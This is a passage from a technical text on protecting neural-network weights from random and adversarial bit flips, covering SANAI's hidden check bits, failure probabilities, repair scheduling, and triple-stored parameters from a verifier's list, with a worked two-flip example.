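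*SANAI* describes a method that repairs weights without using extra memory. It calculates check bits for the high-order bits of important weights and hides them in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers. In its stronger version, each block contains 48 protected bits and can recover from up to 12 errors. If bits flip independently and the check bits remain intact, the binomial distribution gives the probability that a block fails:

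| Share of bits flipped | Probability that a block cannot be repaired |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 1 in a billion |
| 6% | about 3 in a million |
| 12% | 0.35% |
| 20% | 15% |

(The paper gives a larger probability at 3% than at 6%, which must be a misprint.)

With 12% of bits flipped but the layers that hold the check bits undamaged, a protected ResNet-18 was 93.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% without flips. When errors affected those layers too, accuracy fell to 89.3%, compared with 10.8% for an unprotected network.

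The method can also guarantee recovery from some bit flips chosen by an attacker. For language models, each code block covers the top four bits of 12 weights. An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, or 12 per block, which the code can repair. This holds however many weights the attacker changes across the protected layers. In one test, the method exactly restored the protected weights of an 8-billion-parameter model after 1,174,405 such flips.

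This guarantee also assumes that the check bits are intact, and it doesn't cover attacks that flip more than one bit per weight. On a smaller model, an attacker who knew how the blocks were arranged needed about 600 errors to cause the same damage as 26 flips without protection. Assigning weights to blocks with a secret key made this attack fail in all the reported tests with up to 1,300 errors.

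A certificate can protect a network's predictions between memory repairs, while the repairs prevent bit flips from accumulating. Suppose random flips occur in the network's memory once a day on average, and the certificate covers any single flip. Two or more flips occur on 26% of days. If the system repairs the memory every minute, two flips fall between the same two repairs on only about 0.035% of days. This combination does not protect against an attacker who can cause several flips at once.

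### Protecting the parameters on a verifier's list

BFAVerifier's list of unproved parameters can show where repair is most useful. For a network with 110,000 parameters, the list had at most about 660 entries. Storing two extra copies of these 8-bit parameters takes only 1.3 kilobytes, and the system can then use the value found in at least two of the three copies.

This protects the checked input region against any single flip, but not against several, even if they all hit parameters that the verifier has proved safe one at a time. Suppose we protect the two weights in the 8-bit example network that a single flip can exploit. An attacker can still make these two flips elsewhere:

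| Weight | Stored integer before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First input to neuron 1 | 85 | −43 |
| Neuron 2 to class B | 25 | 89 |

Each flip is harmless by itself, but together they give logits of about 0.69 for A and 0.70 for B, so the network predicts B.

*SANAI* reports a similar failure on a much larger scale. With 10% of a ResNet-18 network protected, the method repaired every damaged block in that part after an attack with 500 flips. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was still 1.5% because of damage from flips in the other 90% of the network.

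For larger models, engineers have to estimate which parameters matter, and a poor estimate can make protection useless. In *SANAI*'s tests on language models, ranking layers by the size of their weights missed the small attention layers that attackers target, and the models failed as badly as unprotected ones. A ranking that also used gradients selected those layers.

Abumandour and colleagues argue that many defences leave the high-precision parameters unprotected. Some protect the weights but not the biases, while others protect the bits that a gradient-based search would choose. Yan and colleagues' method also starts from a list of vulnerable bits, then keeps moving them in memory so that an attacker's chosen flips land at random. This works only if random flips are harmless, but a random flip in a 32-bit bias or normalization weight can still do great damage.

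A list also becomes out of date when the weights change. Fine-tuning can shrink a margin or activate a previously inactive neuron, so a parameter that was safe may no longer be safe, and the engineer has to run the verifier again on the new weights. Check bits calculated before fine-tuning can't distinguish an intended change from a fault. *SANAI* found that its hidden check bits survived ten passes of gentle fine-tuning unchanged, but the protected weights may have changed, so a repair could undo part of the training.
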